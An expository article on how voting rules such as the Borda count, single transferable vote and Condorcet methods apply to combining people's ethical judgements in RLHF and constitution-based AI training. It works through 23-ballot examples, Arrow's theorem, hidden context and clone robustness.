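# Voting rules for combining people's ethical judgements in AI training: Borda count, single transferable vote and quadratic voting

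## How ethical judgements enter AI training and where a voting rule applies

A voting rule for AI training combines many people's judgements about how an AI system should behave into a single training target. Some people want a chatbot to defend a view when asked about assisted dying, some want it to lay out the arguments, and others want it to leave the subject to doctors and families. A developer who trains one model for all of them needs a way to settle the disagreement.

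Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, offers several possible voting rules. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. The single transferable vote (STV) eliminates weak options in turn and transfers their votes to the voters' next choices. Quadratic voting gives people a budget to spend on votes, and each extra vote uses more of the budget than the last. The main alternatives to these rules compare options in head-to-head majority contests. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should choose among such rules deliberately, because training on divided judgements applies some rule whether or not they choose one.

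### Training from comparisons and from principles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a prompt and two or more candidate responses, often sampled from the model itself. An evaluator, meaning a person whose judgement the developer collects, picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response a number meant to reflect how much people favour it. The fit needs an assumption about how scores give rise to picks, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

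P(an evaluator prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73 per cent of picks go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points predicts 88 per cent. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

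Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats evaluators as interchangeable observers of one shared standard, and so counts their disagreements as noise. Suppose 13 of 23 people prefer one response and 10 prefer the other. The best-fitting lead for that pair alone is ln(13/10), about 0.26, and 23 people who were all nearly indifferent could have produced the same figure. If the 13 and the 10 hold opposed convictions, the fit resolves a moral dispute, usually by something close to a Borda count.

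In constitution-based training, people supply general principles instead of judging single responses. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. The developer repeatedly draws a principle from the list and has the model revise its latest response to fit it, then trains the model on the final revision. Next, the developer gives a separate language model a prompt, some principles and two responses, and records the probability that it picks each response. These probabilities replace human picks in the reward model's training data.

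Anthropic describes the constitution it published in January 2026 as a crucial part of training its Claude models, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors on its title page, so it already combines different views, though through drafting and review rather than a vote. Halpern and colleagues argue that constitutions in general are a product of aggregation, at the level of principles rather than responses, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

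### Where the rule can go

Conitzer and colleagues proposed adding an explicit aggregation step to RLHF, which they called reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). In ordinary RLHF with rankings, one evaluator ranks the responses to a prompt and the ranking goes straight into the training data. In the simplest form of RLCHF, a jury ranks the same responses, a voting rule merges the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, but every juror must rank the responses, so a jury of 23 produces 23 rankings instead of one.

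A more ambitious form postpones the vote until the developer can predict individuals. The developer trains a function ψ(x, f, y) that estimates how an evaluator with features f would rate response y to prompt x. It then draws up N feature profiles that represent the population affected by the system, predicts a rating for each, and combines the ratings through a function W:

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

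The choice of W matters morally because it can change which response wins. Suppose that 40 per cent of the profiles would rate a response 10 and the rest would rate it 4, while everyone would rate an alternative 5. The divisive response wins by 6.4 to 5 if W is the average, but loses by 4 to 5 if W is the median. The profiles need not match the pool of evaluators, so the developer can correct for an unrepresentative pool. However, the reward then depends on guesses about how people who were never asked would rate the responses, and Conitzer and colleagues expected those guesses to be accurate only for people, prompts and responses like those in the training data.

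A developer can also use the same predictions to hold a vote between finished responses. The developer generates several candidate responses, predicts how each profile would rate them, and uses a voting rule to pick the winner, which then serves as an example for supervised training. Alternatively, the system can run this simulated vote each time a user asks a question and return the winner. The rule then plays no part in training, so the developer could change it without retraining the model. However, this takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates and 1,000 profiles require 20,000 predicted ratings per question.

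In constitution-based training, people can vote on which principles to include. Conitzer and colleagues also considered treating the principles themselves as the voters. Three responses might be ranked one way by helpfulness and another by harmlessness, and a voting rule would combine the two rankings. They sketched a hybrid in which evaluators justify their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list, and the system learns one score for each principle and how to weigh the scores together.

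*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) places the voting rule in the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a reward model fits the comparisons. The paper constructs loss functions whose optima, when the data are the whole population's preferences, correspond to classical voting rules, so a developer could change the rule by changing the loss function. Much of this is still research, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes some of the work that makes the aggregation rule explicit as preprint-level rather than settled practice.

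### What people vote on, and the ballots they fill in

An option in such a vote may be a response, a principle or a policy. Responses are concrete and quick to judge, but a verdict on one response covers only one prompt. A principle such as "take no side on contested moral questions" covers thousands of prompts, though voters have to imagine what it would lead to. A policy is a model's whole pattern of behaviour, meaning the probability of each possible response to every prompt. The policy determines what responses users get, so in a sense it is the right thing to vote on, but nobody can inspect one directly, and Conitzer and colleagues dismissed voting on the possible settings of a neural network as conceptually intractable. They did see merit in voting on probabilities for a single prompt, since a model that always gives the same answer to a controversial question will always leave out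 the same considerations.

Ballots differ in how much they record. A pairwise comparison records only which of two options a person prefers. A ranking of k options contains k(k − 1)/2 such comparisons, which is three for three options and 45 for ten, and also shows which option the person puts first. Ratings add strength of feeling, but one person's 9 may mean the same as another's 6. A budget limits how much strength a person can express. Under quadratic voting, v votes on one option cost v² credits, so 100 credits buy ten votes on one option or five votes on each of four.

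The information collected on ballots limits which voting rules can be used. Totals of pairwise comparisons are enough for a Borda count and for most majority rules, but STV requires each voter's top choice among the options remaining in each round. A developer who has only ordinary RLHF comparisons, with a few pairs from each person, therefore cannot run an STV count.

### Twenty-three evaluators and three winners

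Conitzer and colleagues gave an abstract example of 23 ballots on which three well-known rules disagree completely. Suppose the options are three responses a model could give when asked whether assisted dying is right. Response A argues for a position, B declines to discuss the ethics and suggests talking to a doctor or counsellor, and C sets out the main arguments on each side without giving a verdict.

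| Number of evaluators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With three options, the Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. Response C has six first places and thirteen second places, for 25 points. B has nine and six, for 24. A has eight and four, for 20. The Borda order is C, B, A, so the model learns to survey the arguments.

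Instant runoff, the single-winner form of STV, starts by counting first choices, which give B nine votes, A eight and C six. It eliminates C and transfers those six ballots to their second choices, four to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. The resulting order is ABC, the reverse of the Borda order, so the model learns to argue a case.

In head-to-head contests, a majority of evaluators prefers A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These results form a majority cycle, meaning that whichever response the developer picks, most evaluators would prefer a particular other one. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. Ranked pairs, a majority rule designed for such cases, accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A and B over C, skips A over B, and produces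 the ranking BCA, so the model learns to decline.

The ballots are artificial and the margins are thin. If one evaluator changed their ranking from CAB to CBA, B would win the instant runoff. Still, nobody in the example is confused or dishonest, and the same judgements produce a model that advocates a position, one that surveys the arguments or one that refers people elsewhere, depending on a voting rule that the evaluators never see.

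Standard reward training makes that choice too. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. If a Bradley–Terry model with a separate, unconstrained score for each response is fitted to all 69 comparisons (23 people, three pairs), C scores about 0.06 above B and 0.29 above A. This is the same order as the Borda count gives. The fitted model predicts that a slight majority prefers C to B, although 13 of the 23 people preferred B.

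### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope for a better rule that escapes all such trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on that hope. His theorem concerns rules that turn a set of rankings into one collective ranking, which Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls social welfare functions, to distinguish them from social choice functions, which return only a winner. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no social welfare function for more than two options satisfies all of these conditions:

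- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows regardless of everyone else's.
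- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two sets of ballots agree, person by person, on how x compares with y, the rule orders x and y the same way in both.

Each familiar rule fails at least one condition on the list. Pairwise majority decision meets every condition except social ordering, as the cycle above shows. The Borda count fails only independence. If two of the nine BCA evaluators switch to BAC, C falls from 25 points to 23 and B, which still has 24, wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about B and C.

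The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that independence of irrelevant alternatives, despite its name, excludes information about options that are plainly relevant. Under this condition, the collective ranking of Bush and Gore in the American presidential election of 2000 could not depend on what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot. A defender of the Borda count can similarly reply that the distance between B and C on a ballot is evidence, though weak, of how much the difference matters to the voter.

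Arrow's result shows that no ranking rule can meet all of his conditions when there are three or more options. With two options, simple majority meets them all. The result does not imply that cycles are common, that all rules are equally bad, or that collective judgement is meaningless, although the political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. It also does not cover strategic voting, which has a separate impossibility theorem.

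Most ways around the theorem relax independence, and Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson for rankings. Letting collective indifference be intransitive instead is unattractive, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that it leaves only rules under which each member of some ruling group can block any decision.

Restricting the ballots is more promising where the subject allows it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a line, and every voter likes options less the further they lie in either direction from a favourite point. The three responses can naturally be ordered from reticent to outspoken as B, C, A. Nineteen of the 23 ballots meet Black's condition on this line. The four ABC ballots do not, because those voters want a verdict or else silence, and like a survey of arguments least. If those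 four had voted ACB, the cycle would have disappeared, with C beating A by 15 to 8 and B by 14 to 9.

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. His framework uses only the order of each person's preferences, so ratings and vote budgets fall outside it. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaning in adding one person's utility to another's. A developer who averages ratings, or sums votes that people bought with equal budgets, is assuming that preference strengths can be meaningfully combined across people.

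### How training differs from an election

Results about elections do not transfer unchanged to AI training, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the differences. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and in the usual model every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the options are an unlimited number of prompt–response pairs. Each evaluator sees a handful, only a few evaluators see each pair, and the evaluators may not represent anyone but themselves. Training also has to produce a function that can score any response, including those no evaluator has seen, whereas an election only has to produce a winner.

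Some conditions from voting theory, such as the requirement that a rule never end in a tie, have no clear counterpart when the output is a scale of scores. Others need new definitions. Dai and Fleisig offered several, which use a margin ε to ignore trivial differences and explicitly cover options and people outside the training data. Their version of the Condorcet condition replaces the majority with an average, requiring the reward to favour x over y when the average strength of preference across the population favours x. If two people favour x by 0.1 each and one favours y by 1, the majority favours x but the average favours y.

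Unlimited options also make independence of irrelevant alternatives matter in practice, because the responses ranked alongside B and C depend on what the developer happened to sample. C beats B by 25 Borda points to 24 when the sample includes A, but B beats C by 13 to 10 when it doesn't.

According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model must generalise from the responses people judged to new responses, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled evaluators to the wider population. A guarantee that holds for the ballots can fail when the model generalises. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, studied this problem for unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, treating principles as voters. They extended an earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can score response y above response x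 even though every voter prefers x.

One of their examples needs only one voter. Each response has two features, and the voter's score is half the first feature plus the whole of the second. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter ranks them a, c, b. The reward fitted to these comparisons is also a weighted sum of the features, with a cap on the overall size of the weights. Response a beats both b and c by about 1 on the first feature, while b and c differ by only 0.01 on each feature, so the comparison between b and c hardly affects the loss. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks c below b, even though the only voter prefers c to b.

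This can happen even if no developer imposes such a cap. When voters disagree, training penalises large score differences on disputed comparisons, which limits the weights much as a cap would. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem remains with more flexible reward functions, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. They also showed that weighted sums do satisfy unanimity in an idealised case, where comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal length. Choosing which responses to compare might therefore help, though real response data are far from this ideal. Their model also simplifies by treating each principle as a fixed direction in the space of features.

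The last difference is what happens after the count. A reward model matters only through the policy that training produces from it. In the idealised case, that policy gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β·r), where r is the response's fitted score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. In the 23-ballot example, C leads B by a single Borda point. If the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three responses, training on the fitted scores makes it give C and B almost equally often at β = 1. At β = 50, it gives C about 18 times as often as B and almost never gives A.

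## Proofs about the Borda count, the rule that standard reward training approximates

In the 23-evaluator example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranked the three responses in the same order as the Borda count. A theorem guarantees this match for any set of ballots, provided the developer has enough data and the reward model can give each response any score. To the extent that these conditions hold, everything voting theorists have proved about the Borda count also applies to ordinary reward training.

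### Two ways to define the Borda score

On each ballot, an option gets one Borda point for every option ranked below it, so its total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters. In the 23-evaluator example, C ranks above A on 15 ballots and above B on 10, giving it 25 points.

Dividing by the number of comparisons turns points into a probability. C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, so a randomly drawn evaluator prefers C to a randomly drawn rival with a chance of 54 per cent. The figure is 52 per cent for B and 43 per cent for A. In AI training the rivals come from some sampling process. Let D(z) be the chance that this process produces response z, and let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, with a response counted as beating itself half the time. Then:

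Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · p(y, z)

When all options are equally likely, this gives the same order as the points.

The formula uses only the population's split on each pair, which is what comparison data estimate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no other rule based on points for ballot positions can be computed from these splits alone, apart from rescaled versions of Borda. For example, two voters with ballots BAC and CAB split evenly on every pair, as do two voters with ballots ABC and CBA. Counting first places gives a tie between B and C for the first pair of voters and between A and C for the second, so the pairwise splits cannot determine that count. The Borda count gives every option two points in both cases. Many majority rules also need only the pairwise splits, so the loss function, rather than the comparison data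 alone, commits a developer to Borda.

### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score

Suppose the developer knows p(y, z) for every pair and can give each response its own score r(y). Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of people prefer y to z, and training looks for the scores that minimise this loss:

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

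The minimum lies where the loss stops changing as any one score moves, so the next step is to differentiate with respect to a single score r(y). That score appears both in the terms where y wins and in the terms where y loses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). For a given rival z, the wins therefore contribute −p(y, z)·(1 − σ) and the losses contribute (1 − p(y, z))·σ, where σ is short for σ(r(y) − r(z)). The two products of p and σ cancel, which leaves σ − p(y, z). Summing over rivals gives:

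∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so:

Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) · p(y, z) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. The model therefore reproduces every response's average win rate exactly, though it can be wrong about individual pairs.

It remains to show that a higher win rate means a higher fitted score. Define f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r(z)), the predicted win rate of a response with score t. Each term rises with t, so f does too, and f is the same function for every response. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

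The 23 ballots illustrate the equation. The fitted model predicts that C wins about 51 per cent of the time against B and 57 per cent against A. The true figures are 43 and 65 per cent. Both pairs average 54 per cent.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a paper on tournament results that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, though all of them assumed that the true win probabilities follow the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, including training with a penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, the Borda score equals the predicted win rate plus a constant times r(y). That sum still rises with r(y), so ranking by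 r(y) still gives the Borda order.

The proof relies on several idealisations:

- The developer knows how the whole population splits on every pair. In practice, each response may appear in only one comparison.
- Each score can move without affecting the others, whereas a real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters.
- The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution. If the developer never compared A with C in the 23-evaluator example, the fit would match the two remaining majorities exactly and produce the order A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda order.
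- A best fit exists. If everyone prefers one response to all others, the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows, so there is no minimum unless training penalises large scores.
- The labels keep the split. Many developers replace a divided verdict with the majority's pick before training, which leads to a majority rule, the Copeland rule, instead.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the evaluator's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. Other examples include the criterion an evaluator applied and random lapses of judgement. They prove that when judgements differ for such reasons, training ranks responses by their average win rate across the hidden contexts.

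The main illustration is a chatbot that helps school students in the United States with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Each comparison records which answer a user prefers but not how strongly, so the reward model learns the majority's preference and scores the information low.

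In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the scores learned from simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average utilities. The options were numbered from 0 to 1, and each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Each option from 0.8 up had a utility of twice its number for half the population and zero for the other half. Every option's average utility therefore equalled its number, so option 0.9 had a higher average than option 0.7. But option 0.9 had a Borda score of only 0.5, against 0.8 for option 0.7, because half the population ranked it at or near the bottom.

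They then tested language-model reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4 per cent of 187 test pairs, which came from prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7 per cent, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response in 25.1 per cent and retained much of the ability to judge helpfulness.

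The researchers had to construct part of this conflict. In the original data, the reward model could use the prompt to identify which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. The result shows what can happen when the criterion is hidden, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary datasets hide it.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range signals that people, or criteria, disagree about the response. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the range, one version of the method preferred the harmful answer in 13.4 per cent of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for ordinary training. Ranking this way works well when the disagreement is between helpfulness and harm, but on a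 moral question where reasonable people disagree, it would mark down any response that takes a side.

### Broad acceptability or blandness

Suppose that three of five evaluators rank the options ABC and the other two rank them BCA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B gets seven points, A six and C two. B wins, although a majority put A first and A would beat either rival head to head. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same ballots scores B about 0.31 above A, and so predicts that 58 per cent of evaluators prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

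A first-place majority is therefore not enough to guarantee a win in a Borda count. In the worst case, every voter who does not put an option first puts it last, and the same rival comes second on the ballots the option tops and first on all the others. With k options, an option is then certain to win only if more than (k − 1)/k of the voters put it first, which means more than half the voters with two options, two thirds with three and 90 per cent with ten. The share needed to guarantee a win therefore rises as a developer samples more responses for each prompt.

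One can see this as a form of protection, since two of the five evaluators rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus or compromise response, with broad acceptability rather than deep support. A Borda winner also has an average win rate of at least one half against its rivals, so it cannot lose to every one of them head to head, which is one of the worst failures of some other methods.

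Critics of the Borda count, according to Halpern and colleagues, argue that it rewards blandness. A distinctive answer that many people love and many others hate gets both first and last places, so an inoffensive answer that people rank second can beat it. On a question such as assisted dying, a model trained with this rule may never give a memorable answer, because such answers attract opponents.

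The right description depends on how strongly the voters feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose the three ABC voters would rate A 10, B 9 and C 0, while the two BCA voters would rate B 10, C 9 and A 0. B's ratings add up to 47 and A's to 30, so B is an excellent compromise. Now suppose the three would rate A 10, B 1 and C 0, while the other two care little and would rate B 2, C 1 and A 0. A's total is still 30, but B's is only 7. Borda picks B in both cases because the ballots are identical.

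Siththaranjan and colleagues showed exactly how the Borda count differs from average utility. An option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings of all the options. When a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the percentile changes quickly with utility in the middle and slowly at the extremes, so an option that someone finds disastrous scores only slightly lower than one they dislike. This limits the influence of both fanatics and people with a great deal at stake.

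They also found a case where the Borda winner is harder to defend as a compromise. Sixty per cent of people would get a utility of 10 from option a, 3 from b and 2 from c. Another 30 per cent would get 0, 3 and 2, and the last 10 per cent would get 0, 1 and 2. Option a has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and people prefer it to each of the others by 60 to 40. Yet b has the higher Borda score, 0.60 to 0.57, so reward training would rank b first.

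However, the Borda order matches the order of average utilities when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The two orders can differ when some responses are more divisive than others. Responses to ethical questions are likely to vary in this way, because a firm verdict tends to divide people more than a list of considerations does.

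Some of the Borda count's errors come from the comparisons themselves, which don't record how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose one option gives everyone a utility of 0, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half −1. The second option is better on average. If the figures were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average. People would split evenly between the options in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

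### Clones and the repair by weighting

An option can change the Borda winner without winning itself, as A does in the 23-evaluator example. This is most worrying when the added option is a clone, one so similar to an existing option that every voter ranks the two next to each other.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with 23 evaluators, the developer also samples a paraphrase of B, the response that declines to discuss the ethics of assisted dying. Every evaluator ranks the paraphrase just behind the original.

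| Response | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| A, argues for a position | 20 | 32 |
| B, declines and refers the user elsewhere | 24 | 47 |
| C, sets out both sides | 25 | 35 |
| Paraphrase of B | – | 24 |

The winner changes from C to B, although nobody has changed their mind. B gains 23 points because every evaluator prefers it to its paraphrase, while C gains only 10, from the evaluators who prefer it to B. C still loses if the evaluators split evenly between the two wordings. Each version of B then gets 35.5 points, counting an even split as half a win for each, and C gets 35.

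Cloning an option does not always help it. If the developer instead adds a paraphrase of A, and evaluators again split evenly between the two wordings, C gains 15 points and B gains 11, so C's lead over B grows from one point to five. In general, duplicating a response favours the responses that beat it by a wide margin.

Duplicates, which are rare in elections, are common in generated text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's candidate responses concentrate around a few typical answers, which recur with changes of wording, order or length. A developer can find and merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder to merge because there is no clear boundary between a paraphrase and a different answer. The number of versions of an answer in the data therefore depends on how the model samples and how the developer filters, and the reward depends on that number.

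Procaccia and colleagues proposed that reward training should be robust to approximate clones, which are responses that lie very close to each other. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two responses scores within δ of each other. They proved that standard training with a penalty on large scores fails this test.

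Their repair weights each response by its uniqueness. They treat every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. The weight w(y) of a sampled response is the fraction of this space that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-clone of the third response at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two with about 0.34 and 0.24, while the third and its clone share 0.42.

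Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

L_w(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z w(y) · w(z) · p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ_y w(y) · r(y)²

The last term penalizes large scores, with strength λ. The same steps as before show that the fitted order follows a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to how much of the space that response represents. When the responses are spread evenly, all weights are equal and the method reduces to standard training.

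In the 23-evaluator example, suppose A, B and C each represent a third of the space, and B and its paraphrase share B's third equally. If evaluators split evenly between the two wordings, the weighted scores are about 0.53 for C and 0.51 for each version of B, so C wins again. But if every evaluator prefers B to its paraphrase, B scores about 0.60 and still wins. The guarantee doesn't cover this second case because it assumes that preferences change gradually with distance, so that people choose almost at random between near-identical responses. Evaluators who consistently prefer the shorter of two equivalent answers would break that assumption.

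Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the repair with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions and to simulate three types of evaluator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Standard training scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after they added near-clones. The weighted method gave each topic roughly the same score on both datasets. They say that the test does not show how often clones cause problems in practice.

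The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that with weighting, the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when responses count as close. That is a moral decision as well as a technical one. "A doctor may help a patient to die" and "A doctor may not help a patient to die" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-clones. To base the measure on moral content, someone would have to decide which moral differences matter. The weights can also mislead when a response is bizarre and far from all the others, because it represents a large region and victories over it then count heavily.

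### When the reward model reverses a unanimous preference

Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity when the scores are unrestricted. If everyone prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every other response and also beats y, so x has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when all the scores must come from a formula with shared parameters.

Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* restates the theorem as showing that the failure affects a wide class of loss functions, including every strictly convex loss that can fall below its value at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is in that class, so replacing it with another standard loss does not remove the problem.

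Their example, which Hollender and Kraiczy describe, uses two features and two kinds of evaluator. The larger group values the sum of the features, and the smaller group wants the first feature to be as low as possible. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). The larger group ranks them a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse order. If the larger group makes up two thirds of the evaluators, the best linear fit scores each response at about 0.47 times its first feature and gives the second no weight.

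The construction then places a near-copy beside each response. The copy of c, called c′, has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer c′ to c, the larger because its features add up to 0.01 rather than 0, and the smaller because its first feature is lower. But the copies barely change the best fit, which still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so the reward model scores c′ below c.

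As in the one-voter example, the large differences determine the weights and the tiny one has almost no effect. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the scores could be set freely, the fit could adjust one margin without changing unrelated ones.

More flexible reward models need more responses before they fail. For polynomials of degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with only three evaluators and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features together with the reward. The theorems therefore show that every reward model of the kinds they cover can fail, but not that a large modern one fails often.

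According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Ge and colleagues found that linear reward models violate unanimity under every rule that depends only on which option wins each majority contest, as well as under the Borda count. To fix this, they proposed a modified Copeland rule that fills the ranking from the top. It gives a response the next place only if some linear reward can rank it there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each evaluator's own ranking fits a linear formula.

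A developer can only partly reproduce the idealised case in which Hollender and Kraiczy recovered unanimity. Rescaling comparisons to equal length is easy, but covering all directions of difference evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. The developer would need to do both, because unequal lengths can break unanimity even when the directions are perfectly even.

Thousands of evaluators rarely all agree, so the problem has limited practical importance in ordinary RLHF. It matters more when the voters are a handful of principles, as Hollender and Kraiczy propose for constitution-based training. A response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another could then receive the lower reward.

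### The values of a Borda-trained model

A model trained on Borda scores would tend to give answers that most people rank above most of the alternatives, and to avoid answers that a sizeable minority ranks near the bottom. It would be moderate by its evaluators' standards, but not necessarily neutral. If nearly everyone ranks a condemnation of cruelty above an even-handed discussion of it, the condemnation has the higher Borda score.

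The model's earlier habits would also shape its values, because each response is scored against the responses the model already tends to give. Suppose the 23 evaluators compare responses sampled from a model that declines 60 per cent of the time and gives each of the other two answers 20 per cent of the time. Declining then has the highest Borda score, 0.51 to C's 0.49, and training makes the model decline even more. If the same evaluators, with the same opinions, start with a model that argues for a position 60 per cent of the time, C wins by 0.58 to B's 0.50, and training pushes the model towards surveying the arguments.

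A minority that ranks a response last can stop it from winning even when a majority prefers it, as the two BCA voters did. But a minority that urgently needs a response has no more influence than one that mildly prefers it, so the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant would lose out. The worst-case loss of welfare depends on how noisy people's choices are. Because a response's position in each ranking affects the result, evaluators are also tempted to rank a strong rival to their favourite lower than they think it deserves.

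Hard optimisation would hide the remaining disagreement. In the five-evaluator example, a model that starts by giving A and B equally often would give B about 21 times as often as A after training at β = 10. Three of the five evaluators would rarely see the answer they liked best.

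## Proofs about rules based on majority comparisons

In the five-evaluator example, with three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, the Borda count picks B although A is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one is called Condorcet-consistent. The Borda count is not Condorcet-consistent, and neither is the standard reward training that approximates it. The Copeland rule, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries are all Condorcet-consistent. They differ only in what they do when no option beats all the others.

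### The case for and against a Condorcet winner

If a developer picks any response other than the Condorcet winner, most evaluators would prefer the Condorcet winner to it. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of five ballots, with colours as the options, to argue that a model should give the answer that a majority ranks first.

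Removing a losing option also leaves the Condorcet winner unchanged. On the five ballots, removing C changes the Borda winner from B to A, but A is the Condorcet winner either way.

Training scores every response, not only the best one, so some researchers use a stronger requirement called pairwise majority consistency. Whenever the majorities fit into a single ranking, the rule's whole ranking must agree with every majority. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Borda count fails this requirement. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives a linear programme whose solutions satisfy both this requirement and unanimity. But pairwise majority consistency doesn't constrain the ranking when the majorities form a cycle, so it provides no guarantee in the hardest cases.

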